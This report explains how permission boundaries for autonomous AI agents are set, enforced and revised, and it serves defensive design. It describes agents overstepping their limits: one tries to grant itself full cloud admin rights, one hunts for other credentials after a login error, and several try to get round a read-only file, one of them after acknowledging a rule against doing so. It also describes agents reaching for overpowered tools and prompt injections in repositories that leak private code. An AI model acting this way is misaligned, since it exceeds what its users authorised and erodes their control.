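# Permission boundaries for autonomous AI agents: how they are set, enforced and revised

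## What a permission boundary is and why agents need one

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Depending on its tools, it may read files, run programs, send messages or pay bills, often with no person watching each step. A permission boundary is the enforced limit on what the agent can do, regardless of the instructions it has received or the conclusions it reaches.

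Organisations have long set limits of this kind for employees and ordinary software, and most of the vocabulary comes from that practice, known as access control. Access control is an awkward fit for agents because an agent decides what access to ask for while it is working.

### From a request to an effect

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a small task to show the parts involved. A user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The model itself only produces text. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, turns some of that text into tool calls. A tool call is a single request to do something outside the model, such as listing the issues. GitHub accepts the call because it carries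 a credential, in this case an access token that lets the agent act on the user's behalf. A permission is an authorised operation on a particular resource, such as reading the issues in this repository.

The summary requires two read-only tools. But if the user has supplied an older type of token with broad repository access, the agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can reach. All of this is the agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the credentials and tools within its reach. A narrower token could grant exactly the access the summary requires, but it would stop the agent from doing the user's next job, fixing a failing build, which requires changing code.

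Permission and authority can also differ in less obvious ways. Karp (2026), writing on a computer-security mailing list, describes a service that updates a database whenever someone invokes it. Anyone with permission to invoke the service has the authority to make that update, even without any permission on the database. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that, when agents work in groups, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access. The paper argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss such influence altogether.

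### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much access to give is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. According to the passage, which is reproduced in Levchenko's university course material, *Principles* (2017), the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Two other principles in the paper also apply to agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, and under complete mediation it checks every access to every object.

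"Privilege" here could mean either permission or authority. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary* quotes the computer scientist Mark Miller, who saw "an enormous difference" between the two readings. For agents, authority is the safer reading, because a short list of permissions can let an agent do far more than the list suggests.

In practice, most companies set permissions more coarsely, by job role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says they did this because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. For an agent, though, it argues that a system can work out the permissions when it assigns the task, because the task arrives as text that software can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates least privilege along these lines, saying that an agent should have the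 minimum permissions for its current task and context, and that this minimum should change as the task does.

"Minimum" also has to cover more than the choice of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels:

- the tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has picked
- the details of the call, such as the recipient, file or amount
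- how much of the resulting data goes back to the model
- how much authority a sub-agent receives when the agent passes on part of the work

Permissions that fit perfectly at all five levels can still be too broad. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) compare two plans for the same report. In one, the agent drafts it locally from approved records; in the other, it sends the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly match the second plan are still excessive, because the task never required the disclosure. Organisations also can't count on agents to choose the plan that needs less access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

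### Grants and caps

A grant confers permissions. A cap limits what grants can confer and gives nothing by itself. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, calls its version of a cap a "permissions boundary", which is narrower than the sense the term has for agents, where it covers any limit that something outside the model enforces. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user's effective permissions are those that both the grant and the cap allow, and an explicit denial in either one overrides them. Roughly:

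effective permissions = (granted ∩ allowed by the cap) − explicitly denied

Suppose an administrator grants the GitHub assistant permission to read issues and to delete repositories, while the cap allows reading issues and writing code.

| Permission | Granted | Within the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write code | No | Yes | Refused, because nobody granted it |
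| Delete repositories | Yes | No | Refused, because the cap excludes it |

If the administrator then adds an explicit denial for issues in one confidential repository, the agent loses those too.

The formula is only rough because AWS also lets the owner of a resource attach a policy to the resource itself. Such a policy can grant access that the cap leaves out, but not access that the cap explicitly denies. In one of the documentation's examples, the cap on an employee called Nikhil does not mention the company's store of secrets, but he can read one secret because a policy attached to it names him. If his cap explicitly denied access to that secret, he could not read it.

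Keeping the two apart protects an organisation against bad grants, including those an agent makes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes an internal case in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer, a separate AI model that judges proposed actions in place of a human approver, blocked it. A cap on the roles Claude could grant would have blocked the same request without a judgement about what the user meant.

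Parkinson and colleagues propose two caps on an agent's authority, one above the other. Each agent has a baseline, which is the authority it always holds. Its owner sets the lower cap, the envelope, which is the most authority it may acquire. The organisation's security function sets the upper cap, the ceiling, which consists of combinations that no agent may hold. One such combination is exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out.

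### Employees, programs and agents

Caps and grants worked reasonably well for people and conventional programs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses invoice handling to show how an agent differs. An employee compares an invoice with the purchase order, notices anything odd and decides whether to go ahead. A conventional program applies fixed validation rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing.

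Now suppose the agent discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing will stall without the service, so the agent tries to renew it. If the vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit, the payment passes every check, but the company has entered a contract that nobody authorised. The employee would have recognised the renewal as a new commitment and taken it to a manager, and the program would have stopped because it had no rule for renewals.

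The three therefore need different limits. OpenAI lists a role-based approval policy for the employee, who can judge when it applies. Fixed rules are enough for the program because its developers decided in advance everything it could request. The agent needs authority tied to the task and an independent approval step for new commitments. A lower payment limit would not have helped much, because the problem was what the payment did.

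Wei and Xiong trace the problem to access control's sixty-year-old assumption that trusted code fixes the set of requests a system will receive. An agent composes its own requests as it works. They conclude that limits should describe effects, such as what data is disclosed and to whom, or how much money is spent, and they consider a list of callable tools a poor substitute. The diagnosis is persuasive, but their model is still a specification, and they have not measured it in operation. Someone also has to describe every tool's effects correctly, which in the renewal example means knowing in advance that a payment can amount to a signature.

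### Why agents step outside their task

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The invoice agent did this, as did an agent in Anthropic's incident log that met a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. Anthropic calls such actions tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

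In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's code branch for its own. The log also includes a case where a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. That case falls somewhere between the two, because the agent guessed when it could have asked.

In a prompt injection, instructions that someone else has hidden in a file, web page or tool result divert the agent from the user's task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on the GitHub setup described earlier, in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The broad token made this possible. The fourth cause is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this in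 practice, though it tests every model for it.

This report has much data on only the first cause. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless tasks in 500 scenarios, each with opportunities to overstep, and switched off approval gates. The harness affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing.

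An organisation rarely knows beforehand which of the four it will face, and it may not be able to tell from the logs afterwards. A boundary is useful because it blocks the action in every case, but it cannot stop a harmful action that is within the limits.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the restriction into its prompt, but an instruction depends on the recipient remembering to follow it. AWS's documentation illustrates this with an example about people. An administrator, María, tells her colleague Zhang to attach a certain permissions cap to every user account he creates. Zhang forgets, but the system refuses to create the account because his own cap requires him to attach it, so he goes back and adds it.

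A model also receives its instructions as text, in the same context as every document and tool result it reads, so it can mistake data for instructions. Wei and Xiong give the example of a document containing the words "also copy Bob", which are data but could be taken as authority. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and describes a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a repository where some text tells it to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may well comply, but nothing harmful reaches production if the repository's own rules block unsafe changes and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it.

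Instructions change agents' behaviour, sometimes a great deal. Qu and colleagues ran 76 pairs of scenarios in Claude Code that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. Spelling it out cut the rate of overeager actions from 17.1% to zero with GLM-4.6 as the model, and from 15.8% to 3.9% with Sonnet 4.6. They had picked these scenarios by hand, and when they also varied other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

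Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested an outright prohibition. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue them, playing both the user and the computer. The agent under test needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. With no written rule, the three models tested tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added a rule against this to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. In one of those, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule and then tried to work around it. Because the computer was simulated, these figures measure what the agents attempted and are little evidence of which real protections would have held.

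A second condition for a boundary seems to be that the agent cannot remove it. A file lock that the agent's own account can remove is hardly stronger than a sentence in the prompt. For the same reason, María's policy denies Zhang the right to edit or delete the policies that limit his permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) concludes more generally that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, regardless of what anyone has persuaded the model to do.

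### Setting, enforcing and revising

A boundary has a working life of three stages, and each depends on what the one before hands over.

Before deployment, the agent's owner and the security team decide which tasks the agent will do and estimate its blast radius, the harm it could still do with all controls in force. They then hand over a policy and matching credentials. The policy is a set of written, machine-checkable rules that allow a tool call, refuse it or send it for approval. Much of what they intended can be lost in this handover. Wei and Xiong describe a restriction that begins as "send this summary to Alice", becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and ends as a check that the credential is valid. Nothing then enforces the original restriction, even though every component works as designed.

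While the agent works, every action has to pass an enforcement point, a component outside the model that applies the policy. Some calls go to an automated reviewer or to a person, who may be approving out of habit (Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts). The agent may also receive extra authority as a lease, which expires after a set time. This stage passes on a record, and OpenAI recommends that it include who started the task, which agent acted, what it tried to do and to which destination, what the enforcement point decided and what changed. An investigator can use the last two items to tell a blocked attempt from completed damage.

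The policy owner is the person or team entitled to revise a given limit and answerable for it. The policy owner reads the records, the incident reports and the complaints about blocked work, then widens or narrows the limit and sends a new policy back to the enforcement point. Refusals need as much attention as incidents, because users who find a control too obstructive may move to tools with less oversight. OpenAI advises that when a limit blocks a task, operators should know which limit it was and what evidence would justify an exception. Without this information, the policy owner cannot easily tell whether the limit was too tight or the agent tried to do too much.

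## Setting limits before an agent is deployed

Whoever sets an agent's limits has to do so before the agent has done anything, working from a description of the task and a list of what the agent could reach. OpenAI's enterprise guide supplies questions to ask about a planned deployment. Put into working order, they come to five steps:

1. State the task, including what it excludes.
2. List everything the agent can reach.
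3. Trace which untrusted inputs can influence it.
4. Rank the actions it could take by their effect and by how hard that effect is to undo.
5. Give each action an outcome: allow it, ask someone first, or refuse it.

The GitHub assistant with the broad access token is a convenient example for these steps because Parkinson and colleagues describe its setup in some detail. Its user maintains one public repository, A, contributes to another, D, and owns 48 private ones. The token works in all 50. The task is still to summarise the open issues in A.

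### The task and the agent's reach

A usable task statement includes what the agent may not do. OpenAI's statement for its bug-fixing agent lets it read the code, run approved tests and submit a draft pull request (a proposed change that a maintainer has yet to accept), but forbids it to bypass security controls or deploy code to production. For the summary task, the statement might read: "Read the open issues in A and return a summary to the user. Change nothing, open no other repository, and send the summary nowhere else." Without the second sentence, nobody could tell later whether posting the summary as a public comment was part of the task.

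The reachable surface comes next. This is OpenAI's term for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. If all of the assistant's roughly 40 tools worked in all 50 repositories, it would have about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but it needs only two for the summary.

Building this list from the credentials is safer than building it from the menu of tools. The programs that carry out tool calls can use the full scope of any credential they hold, so hiding 38 tools from the model would not reduce what the token allows. OpenAI suggests asking what would be exposed if someone stole each key or token. Any credential left off the list will also be missed in every later step. Parkinson and colleagues call complete coverage the most demanding assumption in their own proposal, because tools may contain their own credentials and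 servers may keep tokens they were given earlier.

Two further measures describe the possible consequences of this reach. The blast radius is the harm still possible with all controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can do before a person or another system must make an independent decision. The table applies all three measures to the assistant.

| Set-up | Reachable surface | Maximum completed effect | Harm still possible |
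|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token, no other control | About 40 tools in 50 repositories | Publishing private code | Leaked code and unwanted changes in any repository |
| Broad token, a person approves every change | The same | Reading private code | A leak through a careless approval or an overlooked route |
| Read-only token for A, two tools | The issues in A | A wrong or manipulated summary | The user acts on a bad summary |

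The middle row needs care because approval lowers the maximum completed effect a good deal, but the agent can still reach everything it could before. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. An approval step can hold back the reply, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or close another permitted route by which the data could leave.

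### Untrusted inputs and the ranking of actions

Anyone can usually open an issue in a public repository, so the assistant reads text written by strangers. OpenAI advises tracing the path from such content to a consequential effect, then finding the independent boundary that limits it. Here the path has three steps. The text of an issue enters the model's context, the model reads a private repository, and the model opens a pull request on a public repository that includes the private code. With the broad token, nothing blocks any of these steps, but GitHub refuses the second if the token only allows reading A.

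Issues are the most obvious input, but tool results, tool descriptions and messages from sub-agents can also carry instructions. Parkinson and colleagues treat the model itself, along with everything in its context, as potentially adversarial. The designer therefore can't count the model's good judgement as the boundary on any path. OpenAI recommends testing with harmful instructions buried in otherwise useful content and following each attempt through to the affected system. The model's reply alone would not show whether the boundary held.

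Platforms already sort operations by power, which makes it easier to start ranking the actions. GitHub's repository roles run from read through triage, write and maintain to admin. AWS classes each action as list, read, tagging, write or permissions management. Parkinson and colleagues reduce such schemes to three classes, with weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions.

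These weights deliberately leave out confidentiality. Reading a private repository scores 1, the same as reading a public one, and the scheme accounts for the sensitivity of the data separately. A designer who ranked actions by power alone would therefore put reading private repositories, one of the assistant's most dangerous actions, at the bottom of the list. Considering reversibility corrects this, because nobody can recall source code once it is public, whereas a maintainer can revert a bad commit.

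In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), an independent rater mostly agreed with a language model's ranking of tools. The model sorted 3,264 tools into read, write and administer from their names and descriptions, and gave each a cost from 1 to 10. The rater scored 150 of them, agreeing on the class for 82% and coming within two points on the cost for 88%. Of the 27 disagreements over class, 20 were tools labelled "write" in the paper that the rater put under "administer". These disagreements matter because many designers would move from asking to refusing at that boundary. The tools came from a benchmark and had tidy one-sentence descriptions, so real ones may well be harder to sort.

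### Allow, ask or refuse

The last step turns the ranking into a policy. A sensible rule is to allow what the task needs when the effect is small or easy to undo, to ask about actions that the task may legitimately need but that have serious effects, and to refuse everything else. OpenAI counts production changes, movements of sensitive data and material financial or external actions as serious, and wants an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each. In plain words (engineers would write it in a policy language), the assistant's policy comes out like this:

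- **Task:** summarise the open issues in A
- **Credential:** a read-only token for A
- **Allow:** the two issue-reading tools, on A
- **Ask:** nothing
- **Refuse:** every other tool and every other repository

The policy lists nothing under "ask" because the assistant needs no further permissions to write a summary. A request to open a private repository would be a mistake or an attack, and asking a person to approve it could only make things worse. The refusal line also covers tools that do not exist yet. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination. Under this policy, the new action stays blocked until someone reviews it.

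According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token this narrow would have prevented the reported leak of private repositories. But it would not give the agent the access it needs for the user's next request, which is about the failing build in A.

| Action | Policy for the summary | Policy the build fix would need |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues in A | Allow | Allow |
| Read code in A | Refuse | Allow |
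| Write to a separate branch in A and open a draft pull request | Refuse | Allow |
| Merge the change | Refuse | Ask |
| Change settings or access in A | Refuse | Refuse |
| Anything in the other 49 repositories | Refuse | Refuse |

The assistant can't look at the code or repair it. Merging the two columns into one policy would fix that, but the assistant would then have write access while it reads strangers' text for a summary. Keeping a policy for each task works well when the tasks are few and known. But a general-purpose assistant gets tasks that nobody listed, and a build fix can turn out halfway through to need a change in a different repository. OpenAI advises pausing at that point to ask for a decision, rather than quietly widening access or pushing the user into a workaround.

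A policy that a model writes afresh for each task is a poor basis for an agent's limits if nobody reviews it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark, AuthBench, that tested roughly this approach. Frontier models that had to set the permissions before work began withheld some access the task needed and granted some it did not need. Errors in both directions are hard to correct with a simple rule such as "always cut the draft by half". A model's draft may still save the owner time, and the owner can refine it later from records of what the agent used.

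### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

Parkinson and colleagues answer the problem of the next task with their baseline, envelope and ceiling. The agent's authority grows and shrinks between the first two as its work changes, so that at any moment:

baseline ⊆ authority held now ⊆ envelope

The ceiling applies throughout and can rule out single operations as well as combinations of them. In the worked example, the GitHub assistant has the following limits.

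| Limit | Who sets it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent's owner | Read issues in A and D |
| Envelope | The agent's owner | Also read and write code in all 50 repositories, and open pull requests |
| Ceiling | The organisation's security function | No deletions, no administrative changes, and no session that combines untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel |

The summary needs only the baseline permissions. To fix the build, the assistant requests write access to A, which is within the envelope, and receives it for a limited time. In this proposal, the access also uses up part of a budget. A request to delete a repository fails, and the owner cannot approve it.

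The baseline includes the issues in D, which aren't needed to summarize A. A baseline covers an agent's recurring work, so it will rarely be minimal for any one task. The envelope is broader and includes all 48 private repositories. A designer who sets it that wide is relying mostly on time limits and the ceiling for protection.

Owners know what an agent is for, but they are also held up when it stops to ask for permission. An owner with a deadline could talk himself into granting almost any single permission. That is a good reason for the security function to set the ceiling instead. It has no stake in the deadline and can review combinations of permissions that span several teams' systems. It can check the baseline against the ceiling before the agent runs, and it can allow an agent to hold a permission for twenty minutes but not permanently.

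All of this is still a proposal. Parkinson and colleagues' example comes from a short simulation with parameters they chose to make the behaviour visible, and they say it should not be read as an empirical result. The least speculative part is splitting limits between an owner and a central team, which is ordinary practice in cloud computing.

### How common excess authority is

Few organisations seem to adopt a narrow policy. Parkinson and colleagues cite three figures to support this, but in its original source each figure measures something different.

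The broadest figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which found that identities in the cloud use only 1% of the permissions they hold. Simons (2023) announced the report for the company on 28 March 2023. An identity here is a person or a piece of software with its own account. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments across its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's. Over 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to everything. Those two facts largely explain the 1%. An account that holds all of the more than 40,000 available permissions will use only a tiny share of them, however busy it is.

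Microsoft was also selling a product to fix the problem, and its report does not explain how it averaged across accounts. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, such as permission to restore a backup, which is rarely needed. Still, the result was broadly similar a year later. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) covers 209 million identities in its customers' clouds during 2023 and found that they used 2% of 51,000 permissions.

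The second figure, that 99.8% of the GitHub workflows studied had too much authority, is from August 2022. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, such as one that tests new code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) covers 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow permission to change its repository unless the developer specified otherwise. Developers set permissions for only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, and limited 62% of those to read-only access.

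Developers kept the default permissions in 99.8% of their workflows. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that these workflows seldom need to change code, which is plausible, but they did not check what each workflow needed. They also found the repositories through events that GitHub's automation account generated between 2019 and July 2021. That method favours workflows that act on the repository, some of which do need write access. Developers also had little time to adjust, because GitHub introduced finer permissions for workflows only in 2021.

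In February 2023 GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. When it later released a tool that recommends minimum permissions, GitHub wrote that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they did not need because of old default settings. Few people revisit a default, which is the practical case for denying any permission that a policy does not list. In one respect, the assistant's token is worse than those in this study. A workflow's own token is temporary and works in a single repository, as *Granite* (2025) explains, while a personal access token like the assistant's lasts longer and covers several.

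The third figure, on agents choosing unnecessarily powerful tools, comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026). Yang and colleagues built 544 scenarios, each with six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three tools were ordinary and three carried more authority. To see how agents react to trouble, they made ordinary tools fail with temporary errors such as a lost connection. They counted a scenario against the agent if it used a powerful tool while an ordinary one was still untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

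Most of this overreach is a reaction to failure. GPT-5.2 overreached in 53 scenarios. It started with a powerful tool in only five of them, and in 35 it tried two ordinary tools first.

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues reran all the scenarios on eight models, and the rates ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the errors switched off, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of scenarios. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original study, so there is reason for some caution about any single model's rate.

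The rerun also showed that the original measure is lenient. It does not count an agent as overreaching if the agent tries each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one, even though a second attempt at an ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18.0% of scenarios by this measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude's rate was low, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it stopped and reported the errors when it could have tried again.

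Telling agents about the difference helps, but only partly. Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, when each tool's description included its class and cost and the agent was instructed to use the least powerful sufficient tool. Newer models have the same weakness to some degree. FORTIS, another benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, showed substantial overreach among ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A designer who keeps a powerful tool available as a fallback should expect the agent to use it the first time the narrow tool fails, and may do better to make the narrow tool more reliable.

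### Permissions that are dangerous together

Reading public issues, reading the user's own code and opening a pull request are each routine for a coding assistant, but together they can lead to a leak. OpenAI gives two more examples of risky combinations: access to sensitive data with a way to send messages, and a command line with unrestricted internet access. It recommends testing such combinations as carefully as individual tools.

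The best-known rule for this is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the owner of Facebook published on 31 October 2025. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

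A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously, and its actions must be approved by a person or through some other reliable check.

Each of Meta's example agents lacks one property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts. The rule applies to the GitHub assistant as follows, using Parkinson and colleagues' labels.

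| Task | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Outward or state-changing channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the issues in A | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Fix the build in A | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Compare the issues in A with private code | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Copy private code into A to resolve an issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |

An agent remembers what it has read even after it loses permission to read it, so Parkinson and colleagues make the properties sticky within a session. Once a session has accessed private code, it counts as holding sensitive data until someone discards its context, and any sub-agents inherit the label. In their simulation, hidden text in an issue leads the assistant to read private repositories and then ask to open a pull request on D, which the ceiling blocks. The assistant then uses up its budget and loses access to the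 private code, but the ceiling still blocks the pull request when the assistant asks again.

Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then move on to internal systems in the same session, provided it loses its outward channel at that point. Under fully sticky labels, the session would still count as having a channel, so the switch would be impossible. Meta's version seems better for this sequence, because data the agent reads after the channel has closed cannot leave. However, it depends on the channel really being closed, and sticky labels are simpler to enforce, though they also block some legitimate work. The last task in the table needs an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the material before a new session receives it.

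Both versions depend heavily on who applies the labels. Parkinson and colleagues mark only private contents as sensitive, so the build fix has only two of the properties and passes. An attacker could still use a hostile issue to get the assistant to write a flaw into A, which other people may download and run. If A counted as a sensitive system, which Meta's wording allows, the same task would have all three properties and need approval. The designer has to notice this, because it isn't apparent from the rule. In the meantime, a repository setting that lets the assistant propose changes but not merge them removes much of the risk.

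The rule also addresses almost only prompt injection. Meta says that it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The internal coding agent satisfies the rule even though it has access to production systems, where an agent that does more than it was asked could cause a great deal of damage without any attacker.

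### When agents influence one another

A rule that applies within a session does not cover data that leaves it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their sticky labels cannot follow information handed to an unrelated agent. If the GitHub assistant saves its summary in a shared file and a release agent reads that file, the release agent receives a stranger's words as if they came from a trusted source.

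Christophe Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, dated July 2026, attempts to find such connections before deployment. Least autonomy extends least privilege, which concerns what one identity may access, to the authority that arises when an agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence.

The model begins with a tree of the organisation. The whole enterprise is at depth 0, its main branches at depth 1, and so on down to individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on the resources they touch:

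d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. If they share only the enterprise itself, D is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. The factor is divided by four with each level down, to 1/8, then 1/32. F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2, taken as the larger of the two resources' values. Because F can at most double the result, a sensitive pair close together never outranks an ordinary pair one level further apart. Parisel calls the distance a "compositional blast radius", although it measures how much of the organisation two actions span and has no term for the harm they do.

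In the paper's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to a branch called Operations, so a rate feed in Finance and a signing key in Engineering meet at depth 1. Both have a multiplier of 1.75, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. One agent can write audit evidence in Operations and read legal records in the Corporate branch. These meet only at the top, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. The company limits each agent's span to 0.5, so this agent exceeds the limit even without contact with any other agent.

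In the influence graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another when two conditions hold. The first condition is that one agent can write to something the other reads, or that the two can message each other directly. Parisel counts messaging as influence in both directions, since even a one-way instruction brings back results that may contain instructions. The second condition is that the pair spans enough of the organisation. For a shared resource, the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read must reach a threshold, here 0.21875.

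An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents further along the arrows can do. A system passes if every agent's effective autonomy stays within the budget, someone has explicitly authorised every arrow, and no group of agents can collude in certain ways.

In one of the collusion cases, a requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue, and an approving agent reads the queue and decides whether to release what the first agent requested. An ordinary review would miss the risk, because both agents stay well within the budget of 0.5 and each has permissions that look reasonable for its job. The graph has an arrow from requester to approver, while the authority to approve runs from approver to requester, so the requester may be able to influence the decision about its own request. The model flags the pair as worth checking, but this does not show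 that anything has passed between them.

The method would probably miss the summary file, though. Suppose the file belongs to one Engineering department and is the only thing the assistant can write. Suppose also that the release agent reads both the file and a signing key in another Engineering department. Engineering is at depth 2 in Parisel's tree, so the distance is at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, which is far below the threshold, and no arrow appears. Distance across an organisation chart is a rough stand-in for danger, and it does not reflect where text came from. A security team could lower the threshold, but it would then have many more arrows to authorise.

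Parisel acknowledges other gaps. Reading a record and deleting it have a distance of zero because both actions touch the same resource. The model does not account for time, so it cannot represent an approval that depends on conditions or a permission that takes a while to withdraw. It also needs an accurate tree, a label for every resource, and a list of which approvals unlock what. Most of the effort would go into keeping these inputs correct as teams add tools and agents. The computation is light by comparison, since 100 agents with 50 actions each make about 25 million pairs to compare.

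Least autonomy is a design-time model, and Parisel has tried it only on the invented company. Nobody has yet reported how many real problems it finds in a working deployment or how many harmless arrangements it flags, so a team adopting it now would have to choose the threshold and budget largely by judgement.

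## Checking each action against fixed rules

While an agent works, the enforcement point checks each call against the policy. It follows fixed rules, so the same call, under the same policy and after the same history, always gets the same decision, no matter how persuasive the text was that led the model to propose it.

### One call from proposal to effect

Suppose the GitHub assistant proposes to list the open issues in repository A. The enforcement point first puts the call into a standard form, because a model can write the same request in many ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives three versions of one email request, including one with its fields in a different order and another with an extra empty field. Faramesh converts all three to identical text and computes a short fingerprint from it, which identifies the request from then on.

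The standard form also has to describe what the call does. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) built a gateway with a connector for each service. The connector translates a call into a description of the agent, the action, the resource, and the records and fields involved. If the connector omits a field, no rule can refer to that field.

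Next, the platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the model writes. Otherwise an agent could escape its policy by claiming to be another agent. The user's identity matters too, and OpenAI describes a token for each task that links the agent's runtime, the person or system that started the work, and the work's permitted purpose.

In Millstone and colleagues' gateway, the enforcement point checks each call against a policy written by the data's owner, which sets the most any agent may do. The agent's builder can add a second policy, but only to narrow the first. The gateway then permits the call, denies it, or holds it for a decision elsewhere. It refuses the call if a policy fails to load or the identity is missing. It can also limit a permitted call, for instance by capping the number of records a query returns.

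A permitted call needs a credential. The gateway can keep GitHub's token itself, so that the model never holds a token it could misuse. Another option, which OpenAI recommends, is to exchange the task token for a short-lived one that works only for a specific resource and action. Faramesh issues a signed permit tied to the request's fingerprint and the policy version. The program that carries out calls rejects any call without a matching permit, so an agent can't get permission for one email and send another.

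GitHub then returns the issues. This reply also needs checking, because private text can't be withdrawn once it reaches the model. Millstone and colleagues' gateway drops prohibited records, removes fields and masks matching text before passing the reply on. The enforcement point also logs its decision. In Faramesh, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering easier to detect.

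### What makes an enforcement point trustworthy

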